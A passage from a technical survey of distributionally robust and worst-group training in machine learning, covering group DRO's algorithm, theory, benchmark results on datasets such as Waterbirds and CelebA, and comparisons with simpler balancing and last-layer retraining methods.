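Any such set also covers groups that interest no one, such as the hardest cases from every accent combined. With the 0-1 loss, the worst distribution puts as much probability as the set allows on the misclassified cases. The worst-case risk then depends only on the overall error rate, so minimizing that risk gives the same classifier as minimizing the error rate. Weihua Hu and co-authors drew attention to this problem in 2018. DRO can change the classifier only if the training loss distinguishes between errors, as the log loss does.

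In a simulation with two groups and a linear classifier, ERM began with high accuracy for both, but on most runs one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds of users leaving and joining. With DRO, it stayed at about 80%.

The researchers also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, varying the mix of African-American English and Standard American English. Each of 1,000 online workers used one system to retype ten tweets in one dialect, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for the majority dialect.

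Nobody in this study left a service, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed. Users of the minority dialect were also more satisfied than the majority, which DRO was not meant to achieve. Comments suggested that people valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss was an imperfect measure of what they wanted. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the groups that DRO protects may not match those that have suffered discrimination.

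### Nonconvex models and small batches

Operations researchers usually sought formulations that a solver could solve exactly. This is rarely possible with a neural network, because its loss is not convex in its parameters. For their fixed-penalty objective, Sinha and colleagues could prove only that training approaches a point where the objective's gradient is nearly zero, though at the same rate as ordinary nonconvex training.

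Worst-case training was also hard to scale to large datasets. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, updates the model on a small random batch of cases at a time. This suits ERM because the average loss on a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the average on all the data. But the weight that worst-case training gives a case depends on the losses of all the others. Duchi and Namkoong recomputed the weights over the whole training set at every step, which is slow with millions of cases.

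Computing the worst-case loss within each batch gives biased results. Suppose a tenth of all cases have a loss of 2.0 and the rest 0.1, so that CVaR over the worst 10% is 2.0. A random batch of ten contains no high-loss cases 35% of the time, so the highest loss in a batch averages only 1.34.

Fixing the dual variable avoids the bias. For a chi-square ball of radius r, the worst-case risk is the lowest value over η of

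η + √(1 + r) × √(E_P̂[max(ℓ − η, 0)²]).

Once η is fixed, the learner only has to minimize the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)², which works with batches of any size. Examples with losses below η have no influence, and large losses count disproportionately. Hashimoto and colleagues trained their models this way and tuned η as a hyperparameter. Sinha and colleagues' method, which fixes the penalty γ, also works with batches of any size. In both methods the user gives up direct control of the radius, because the radius that corresponds to a given η or γ changes as the model improves.

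### From sampling error to known groups

The purpose of the ambiguity set also changed. Duchi and Namkoong's ball guards against sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. The sets in adversarial training and in Hashimoto and colleagues' method do not shrink, because more data does not stop an attacker or increase a minority group's share of the population. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed distributional shift as a safety problem.

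When the learner knows which group each case belongs to, she can use a much smaller set of distributions, containing only mixtures of those groups. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann did this for linear regression in 2015. They assumed that the coefficients differ between groups and looked for the single set of coefficients that maximizes the smallest share of variance explained in any group. They called the solution the *maximin effect*.

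Suppose one predictor has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1 in one group and 3 in another. Predicting with a coefficient θ reduces the variance in a group with true coefficient b by 2θb − θ². If the groups are equally large, ordinary regression gives θ = 2, which does not reduce the variance in the group where b = 1. The maximin effect is 1, which reduces the variance by 1 in that group and by 5 in the other. If the true coefficients were −1 and 2, the maximin effect would be zero, because any other value would make predictions worse in one of the groups. In general, the maximin effect is the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of the groups' coefficients, so it retains only effects that the groups share.

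In 2019 Mehryar Mohri, Gary Sivek and Ananda Theertha Suresh applied the idea to *federated learning*, in which many devices or institutions train one model without pooling their data. The usual objective weights each participant by its amount of data, although the model's eventual users may be distributed quite differently. Their *agnostic federated learning* instead solves

min over θ of max over λ in Λ of Σ λₖRₖ(θ),

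where Rₖ is the risk on participant k's data and Λ is a set of possible mixing weights. The algorithm alternates between updating the model to reduce the loss and shifting weight toward the participants with the highest losses. If Λ contains every possible mixture, the worst one puts all its weight on a single participant, and the objective becomes the largest average loss over known groups, as in group DRO.

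## Training for the worst group

One reason to define groups in advance is that, as the last section mentioned, DRO over a divergence ball gives the same classifier as ERM with the 0-1 loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016; final version 2018) and proposed groups as the remedy.

### Why a divergence ball leaves the best classifier unchanged

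The theorem covers φ-divergence balls that contain only reweightings of the training distribution. The worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate e, because averaging the weights over all the errors leaves the expected loss the same and, since φ is convex, cannot increase the divergence. For a chi-square ball of radius 1, the worst-case rate is e + √(e(1 − e)), the mean loss plus one standard deviation. An ordinary error rate of 10% gives a worst case of 40%, and 20% gives 60%. From 50% upward the worst case is 100%, because the reweighting can then put all the probability on the errors.

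For every φ-divergence, the worst-case error rate rises with the ordinary error rate e. Suppose reweighting within the allowed divergence can raise e to at most w, where w is below 1, and a second classifier has a higher error rate e′. If e′ is at least w, reweighting can raise it further, so its worst case exceeds w. If e′ is below w, weights of w/e′ on the errors and (1 − w)/(1 − e′) on the correct cases raise it to w. Both weights are closer to 1 than those for the first classifier, so by the convexity of φ they use less of the allowed divergence, and reweighting can raise the error rate beyond w. Therefore, if some classifier has a worst case below 100%, the one with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case error rate.

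Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as the log loss, but Hu and colleagues found that this helps less than expected. When the training distribution is known and any classifier is allowed, DRO with the usual losses has a solution that, like ERM's, predicts the most likely label for each input. With limited data and a limited model, DRO for two classes behaves like ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. A steeper loss can change the classifier, as it did for Hashimoto and colleagues, but it also makes training more sensitive to outliers.

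Their remedy lets nature change how common each group is, but not the distribution within a group. Suppose one of two groups makes up 90% of the cases. The first classifier errs on 10% of each group, and the second errs on 5% of the large group and 55% of the small one. Both err on 10% of cases overall, so the chi-square ball gives both a worst case of 40%. If nature can only reweight groups, it can raise the small group's share from 10% to 40%, and the worst case is 10% for the first classifier and 25% for the second.

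Hu and colleagues tested this in 12 settings with linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5. The groups were either the classes or subcategories of them. On the Adult dataset of census records, ERM had an ordinary error rate of 15.3% and a worst-case error rate of 30.4% when the class frequencies could shift. DRO without groups had almost the same results. DRO with groups had a higher ordinary error rate, 18.7%, but its worst-case rate was only 19.1%. In the 12 settings, DRO with groups had a lower worst-case error rate than ERM in 11, and DRO without groups did in only two.

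### The largest group loss

*Group DRO* goes further and lets the group frequencies change without limit. With m groups, whose distributions are P₁, …, Pₘ, the ambiguity set contains every mixture Σ q_g P_g, where the weights q_g are nonnegative and sum to 1. The learner solves

min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ),

where R_g(θ) is the model's average loss on group g. As in agnostic federated learning, this single maximum covers all the mixtures, because the risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses.

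The learner no longer has to choose a radius, but she has to choose the groups and know which one each training case belongs to. The deployed model does not need group labels.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) used topics as groups. It measured language models by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average log loss per word, so lower is better. A model trained on Yelp restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Training on the same reviews mixed with nine times as many sentences from news stories raised that perplexity to 43, because ordinary training concentrates on the more common text.

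They sorted the sentences automatically into ten topics and applied CVaR to topics instead of single sentences, which lowered perplexity by 5.5 points. Without topics, perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst-case set could then consist of garbled sentences unlike any real use. They also estimated how unpredictable each topic's text is and subtracted this estimate from the topic's loss. News is harder to predict than reviews, so without this correction training concentrated almost entirely on news, even where the model could not improve.

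### Updating the weights

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the standard algorithm for group DRO. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, starting with equal weights, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw a training case from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where the loss is the current model's loss on that case and η is a step size.
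3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss on that case, with the size of the step multiplied by q_g.

Suppose there are three groups, η is 0.5, and the first two draws come from groups C and A.

| Update | Group drawn | Loss | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
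| 1 | C | 2.0 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.247 | 0.202 | 0.550 |

The first update multiplies C's weight by e, about 2.72, which gives 0.906. The three weights then sum to 1.573, and dividing each by this sum gives the second row. The model takes a gradient step on the case from C, scaled by 0.576. The second update multiplies A's weight by only e^0.2, about 1.22, and the gradient step on the case from A is scaled by 0.247.

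A group's weight is proportional to the exponential of η times the sum of the losses drawn from it so far, so small differences in loss build up. If η = 0.01 and C's loss stays 0.1 above the others, C's weight is 2.7 times that of A or B after 1,000 draws from each group, and about 22,000 times after 10,000. Normally the model improves on C before then, and weight shifts to the other groups.

The algorithm of Oren and colleagues instead gave the maximum allowed weight to the topics with the highest average loss so far. The weights could therefore change abruptly, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version changes the weights gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. In practice, it uses small batches instead of single cases.

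When the loss is convex, group DRO has a saddle point, so the model that solves it also minimizes the weighted average loss for some fixed set of group weights. These weights describe the least favorable mixture of groups, and finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. When the loss is nonconvex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two cases in which a compromise model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimizing the weighted average loss with any fixed weights gives a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of the cases.

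### Birds, hair color and negation

They tested the algorithm on tasks with a *spurious correlation*, meaning that a cue matches the label in most training cases but is not reliably connected to it. Each group combines one label with one value of the cue, so there are four groups in the first two datasets and six in the third.

| Dataset | Label | Misleading cue | Training cases | Smallest group |
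|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow and contain a negation |

They built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 for the images and a pretrained BERT for the text. The next table shows worst-group accuracy on test data, in percent.

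| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on parameters | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty on parameters | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 |

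With standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. The networks had so many parameters that they classified at least 99% of the training cases in every group correctly, whichever objective they minimized. When the loss is close to zero on every training case, it is also close to zero in every group, so a model that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. The low test accuracy therefore came from poor generalization. On Waterbirds, for example, the ERM network fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land but did not reliably recognize new ones. Group DRO raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points, however, so the choice of objective can matter somewhat even for networks that fit all their training data.

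Regularization prevents the network from fitting every training example, so it has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. Sagawa and colleagues increased the usual penalty on large parameters 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA. On Waterbirds, ERM then fit the small groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the training data. Group DRO's worst-group training accuracy stayed at 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images.

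Early stopping had a similar effect. The researchers trained the image networks for a single pass through the data instead of 50 or 300, and BERT for three passes instead of 20. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped even though stronger penalties did not. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was less than three points below ERM's.

Neither regularization nor group DRO was enough on its own. Regularization made ERM's worst-group accuracy much lower on both image tasks.

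Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalize worse than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g training cases and tuned the constant C. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 cases and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training focuses more on the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

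### Why the weights stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) gives a theoretical account of the failure without regularization. It covers every method that repeatedly minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, including those, such as group DRO, whose weights change during training. In linear models with more parameters than training cases, and in very wide neural networks, these methods produce nearly the same model as ERM. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result.

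Linear regression shows why reweighting can leave the final model unchanged. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, however the training examples are weighted. If the parameters start at zero, they therefore remain a linear combination of those inputs. When the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example exactly, so training that continues until it fits them all reaches the same parameters under any weighting. Early stopping helps because the weighting still affects the parameters before that point, and a strong penalty changes the final parameters.

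The right amount of regularization depends on the data, and choosing it requires enough validation cases from the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, and they warned that tuning would be noisier with validation data as skewed as the training data. If a group has ten validation cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 13 points, which is too large to tell most of the settings in the table apart. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods, including group DRO, with scarce and strongly biased data. They concluded that the choice of model and settings is unreliable when the validation set has too few minority cases.

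Training for the worst group can still help when the group labels are inexact. In a further test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Training with these groups gave 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

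### How many cases and steps

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the average of their algorithm's models over T steps has an expected worst-group risk that exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

2m√(10(B²G² + L² log m)/T).

B bounds the size of the parameters, G the size of the gradients, and L the loss. The algorithm needs on the order of m² log(m)/ε² steps to get within ε of the optimum, and each step uses one case.

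Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, reduced this to m log(m)/ε² cases, which is 64 times fewer for 64 groups, ignoring constants. No algorithm can do better than order m/ε². The earlier algorithm is slower because it draws all groups equally often, so when nearly all the weight is on one group, most draws change the model little and a few change it a great deal. One of their methods draws a case from every group at each step, and another draws a single case per step, picking groups with high weights more often. Zhang and colleagues also found that two earlier proofs of similar rates had mishandled the dependence between successive steps.

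Real groups differ in size, and a learner cannot always collect more cases from the smallest. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that takes larger batches from larger groups. It learns from a group with n cases at nearly the 1/√n rate achievable by training on that group alone, as long as n is at most the square of the smallest group's size. If the smallest group has 56 cases, this holds for groups of up to 3,136.

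Other theorists asked how many cases any learning method needs if it can draw freely from k groups. They described the set of classifiers by its *VC dimension* d, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, posed the question as an open problem because the best upper bound was well above the lower bound of order (d + k log k)/ε². *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) considered whether about (d + k)/ε² cases are enough. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gave an algorithm that needs only this many, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of k/ε.

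Covering extra groups therefore takes few extra cases. With d = 1,000, ten groups and ε = 0.1, training a separate classifier for each group takes on the order of a million cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. Training a single classifier that does nearly as well as possible on the worst group takes about 101,000, hardly more than training for one group alone. Cases from all the groups help to choose the same classifier, so each further group adds roughly the number of cases needed to measure its error rate. The result assumes that the learner can get new cases from whichever group she needs.

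The guarantees for neural networks are much weaker. Without convexity, theorists usually prove only that training approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, as Sinha and colleagues did, and the worst-group loss there can still be high. Khan and Xu (2026) compared the known rates in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*. Group DRO is linear, and therefore concave, in the group weights. For problems that are concave in the variable being maximized, the earlier methods they list for a continuing stream of new cases need on the order of 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁸ cases. At the faster of these rates, halving ε takes 64 times as many cases, compared with four times as many in the convex theory.

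### Groups that stay hard

If the model cannot improve on the hardest group, that group's weight keeps growing until the others hardly affect training. Zhang and colleagues suggest minimizing the average loss over the k worst groups instead of the single worst one, which limits any group's weight to 1/k.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a penalty of strength α on the KL divergence between the group weights and equal weights. By the argument for KL balls, the weights that maximize the weighted loss minus this penalty are proportional to exp(loss/α). For group losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the hardest group gets a weight of 0.58 at α = 1 and more than 0.999 at α = 0.1.

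They trained a network to sort chest scans into four diagnoses and treated each combination of gender and diagnosis as a group. Only five training scans came from women with squamous cell carcinoma. The table shows their results as F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

| α | Average over men and women | Women with squamous cell carcinoma |
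|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain group DRO) | 0.804 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.759 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.787 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.787 | 0.32 |

The best result came at α = 0.5, but the scores rise and fall without a clear pattern, and the validation set had only 155 scans. In the published formulas, the weight update does not contain α and the penalty does not depend on the network's parameters, so changing α should have no effect. Unless the code differs from the formulas, the differences in the table are due to chance.

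Their update also treats a group that is missing from a batch as if its loss were zero. With random batches of eight from 734 scans, the group of five appears in about 5% of batches, while the 125 women with adenocarcinoma appear in about 77%. The smaller group's loss would have to be roughly 15 times as high for its weight to grow at the same rate. Drawing groups with equal probability, as the original algorithm does, avoids this.

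Limiting the weights does not address why a group stays hard. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) grouped patients by which combination of medical tests they had undergone. Some combinations reveal less about the diagnosis, so even the best possible model has a high loss on those patients. Suppose one group has a loss of 0.65 and could reach 0.60 at best, while another has a loss of 0.40 and could reach 0.10. Group DRO concentrates on the first group, although the second group's loss could fall much further.

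Konti and colleagues therefore minimize the largest *excess loss*, the difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for it. This applies Savage's regret to groups, and Oren and colleagues' topic correction served the same purpose. The new method also gives each group its own encoder, which maps its test results into a shared representation, so data from one group can improve predictions for another even when they have no tests in common. On three medical datasets, it reduced the worst-group loss by up to 79% and the excess loss by up to 95% compared with other methods.

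The lowest achievable loss for each group is unknown, so the researchers estimate it by training models on each group separately. A small group may have too little data to train a good model, which makes the estimate too high and hides some of the possible improvement. To correct for this, they subtract a margin, which they call a heuristic, that is larger for groups with fewer patients.

### Worst-group training with privacy

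*Differential privacy* limits how much replacing one person's record can change the probabilities of the possible trained models. The standard training method shortens, or *clips*, any case's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, and adds random noise. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) points out that clipping can cancel the group weights. For example, if a group's weight lengthens a gradient from 1 to 5, a clipping limit of 1 shortens it back to 1.

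The method leaves the gradients unweighted and draws more cases from groups with high weights. Drawing from a group more often reveals more about its members, so the method also lowers that group's clipping limit so that every group has the same privacy guarantee. In experiments, this gave higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering average accuracy. But because privacy restricts the influence of each record, a group's size limits its total influence on the model, and larger groups can still outweigh a very small one.

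## Does worst-group training beat simpler methods?

When later researchers gave simpler methods the same careful tuning as group DRO, its lead over them shrank or disappeared on most benchmarks.

### Domains outside the training data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied image classifiers trained on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested on a new one. Earlier researchers had tested their methods under different conditions, and some had not said how they chose their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM, group DRO and seven other methods on seven image datasets under identical conditions, training 45,900 networks in total.

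When settings were chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% on the unseen domains, group DRO 65.5%, and the best method 67.2%. Even when settings were chosen with data from the test domain, group DRO was slightly behind ERM, at 68.4% versus 68.9%. About three quarters of the gap in the first comparison came from one dataset, DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. DomainNet includes both photographs and rough sketches, so group DRO may have concentrated on domains where the network could not improve much.

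This benchmark measures performance on new domains, which group DRO does not guarantee. Group DRO's ambiguity set contains mixtures of the training domains, and a new domain is rarely such a mixture. The results are good evidence against using group DRO as a general remedy for distribution shift, but they provide little evidence about how well it protects a known group.

*ERM++* (2023) improved ERM by tuning the length of training, the starting parameters and the regularization more carefully. It outperformed earlier ERM baselines by more than 5% on five datasets and beat the best specialized methods.

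In 2021 Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in real applications, such as when tissue images come from a new hospital. According to *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, the specialized methods did not improve on ERM in most of these applications.

In 2023 Jiashuo Liu and colleagues examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, including US census records from different states, and found that the most common kind was a change in the relation between inputs and labels. For example, people of the same age and occupation may earn less in another state. DRO methods did not consistently beat standard ones such as ensembles of decision trees. A DRO method can prepare for such a change only if its ambiguity set contains a distribution with a similar change, and reweighting the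 training cases often does not produce one.

### Balancing the groups

The fairest test of group DRO uses known groups whose frequencies change. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with two simple ways to balance the training data. *Subsampling* discards cases at random until every group is the size of the smallest. *Reweighting* keeps all the cases but draws those from small groups more often. The paper also tested balancing classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels.

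They tried up to 50 random settings for each method on each dataset, ran each setting five times, and selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data, in percent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
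| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO had the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and the differences between the methods that use group labels were not statistically significant. Subsampling took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. On Waterbirds, subsampling reached 89.1% with 224 of the 4,795 training images.

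ERM did much better here than in the original group DRO experiments, where ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Much of group DRO's apparent advantage therefore depended on how ERM was tuned.

Worst-group training does beat the simpler methods on MultiNLI, however. Its 78.0% is close to the 77.7% in the original experiments, and no other method reached 70%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the dataset explains this, since the misleading negation words help the classifier in only a small proportion of cases. About 7% of the training cases contain one.

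### Why discarding data can work better than reweighting it

As the last section explained, reweighting can lead to the same model as ERM when a linear model fits every training case. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* illustrates this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, with or without a small penalty on the parameters. With a penalty 100 times larger, the three methods reached different parameters but no longer fitted the training data exactly.

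Besides a linear model or a very wide, fully connected network, the theorems need two strong assumptions:

- Training continues until the model fits the data, and any regularization is too weak to prevent this.
- The weights do not shrink to zero for any case. The results without regularization also generally assume that the weights settle down.

The proof for wide networks treats them as linear models whose features stay fixed during training. Practical networks learn their features, so the result may not carry over to them. For classification, the proof covers wide networks only when training includes a small regularization penalty, because without one the parameters grow without bound and the linear approximation fails. The theory therefore plausibly explains why reweighting gives weak results in large networks, but it does not rule out an improvement in any particular network.

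It also suggests why subsampling is different. Under these assumptions, the final model depends on the training cases and the initial parameters, but not on the weights. Subsampling removes cases from the training set, so it can change the final model.

In linear classification, the final boundary is the one with the widest margin, as in an SVM. Suppose there is one feature, with 3,500 cases of class A drawn from N(0, 1) and 56 of class B drawn from N(8, 1). The SVM puts the boundary halfway between the closest cases of the two classes. The largest A case is typically about 3.6 and the smallest B case about 5.7, so the boundary is near 4.6. Class B's error rate is then more than ten times what it would be with the boundary at 4. Repeating the B cases does not move the boundary, but discarding all but 56 of the A cases moves it to about 4 on average.

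*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a result of this kind for SVMs, showing that discarding data to balance the groups lowers the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues saw a similar difference in a simulated task with 1,200 irrelevant features. Subsampling led the model to rely on the right feature, but reweighting did so only if they stopped training at the right time.

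### Retraining only the last layer

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Wilson proposed another simple method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They found that a network trained with ERM on pictures of birds learns features of both the bird and the background. If so, the network already has the features it needs, and its errors come from how the last layer weights them.

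*Deep feature reweighting* first trains the whole network with ERM, without group labels. It then keeps the features fixed and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a smaller dataset with equally large groups. Delzer and Bender report that a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data gave results similar to group DRO's.

This saves labeling, because only the smaller set needs group labels. But *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the method needs this set to be balanced and free of the misleading correlation. The smallest group limits the set's size, so if only eight labeled images show a blond man, a balanced set with four groups has 32 images.

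### Guessing the groups

Other methods try to train without group labels. *Just Train Twice*, introduced by Evan Liu and colleagues in 2021, first trains a network briefly with ERM and collects the training cases that the network misclassifies. If the network relies on a misleading cue, these should mostly be cases where the cue is absent or points to the wrong label. The method then trains a new network on the training data with each of these cases repeated many times.

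Liu and colleagues reported that Just Train Twice (JTT), which needs no group labels in training, closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reran JTT with their own tuning, its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1%, only 0.6 points above ERM and 6.4 points below group DRO. Reweighting the classes, a simpler method that also needs no group labels in training, averaged 76.2%.

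Just Train Twice also needs group labels for tuning, since the user has to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy, using validation data without group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Just Train Twice dropped to about 54%, below ERM at 58%, while group DRO dropped to 66% and group subsampling to 68%. The researchers concluded that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it. Someone who can label only a few hundred cases should therefore start with the validation set.

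More elaborate ways of finding groups have had mixed results. Delzer and Bender clustered heatmaps of the image regions behind a network's decisions. This identified the groups almost perfectly when the misleading cue was the brightness of the background, but found no usable groups when the cue was gender. On one set of tissue images, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with the true groups but 38.6% with inferred groups, which was worse than the uncorrected network's 42.1%.

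*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) tested five earlier methods that infer groups or need few group labels. Four of the five had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on photographs from CelebA. On comments from CivilComments, four of the five had worst-group accuracy of 16% to 27%, compared with 37% for ERM.

### Very small groups

Most older benchmarks have validation sets with plenty of cases from the smallest group. Delzer and Bender made the problem harder by giving each minority group only eight training images and two validation images in eight of their nine tests. They compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC removes the direction that represents the misleading cue from the network's features, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network's sensitivity to it. Counterfactual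 knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's decision. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

The table shows their test results in percent, averaged over the nine tests, for the runs in which every method that needs group labels had the true labels.

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
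|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

The comparison puts the two older methods, group DRO and last-layer retraining, at a disadvantage. To give every method the same starting point, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network already trained with ERM. Most of these networks classified all their training images correctly, so group DRO had little training loss left to reduce. Last-layer retraining had no held-out data and reused images that the network had already fitted. CFKD had a teacher network trained on balanced data. The teacher stood in for a human expert, but it also gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked.

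Group DRO more than doubled the average worst-group accuracy, even though most tests had only two validation images per minority group. CFKD's lead is also consistent with the theory above, because CFKD adds new cases instead of reweighting the old ones.

### Changes within a group

Group DRO assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. According to Shen and colleagues, by 2026 the main methods performed about equally well when only the group frequencies changed, and further tuning did not help. They therefore also changed the distribution within the smallest group. On CelebA, where that group is blond men, they used images of men without glasses for training and validation and images of men with glasses for testing.

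Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was then 59.2%, compared with nearly 87% in the ordinary test by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. Last-layer retraining reached 65.5%. A hierarchical version of DRO reached 72.4% by also training against shifts in each case's features, with the size of the shift depending on the group.

Someone has to choose that distance for each group and how far the group weights may move from equality. Shen and colleagues learn these settings during training. An inner optimization fits the last layer to the worst mixture of groups in the training data, and an outer one adjusts the settings and the earlier layers to reduce worst-group loss on the validation data. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 82.8%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 34.8% with group DRO and 57.4% with their method, or 59.5% when all groups shared one distance.

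The learned distances account for only part of this gain. With the distance fixed at zero, the method still reached 77.0% on CelebA and 57.9% on CivilComments. The outer problem trains most of the network on the validation data, which competing methods use only for tuning, so the method in effect has more training data.

### Choosing the training mixture

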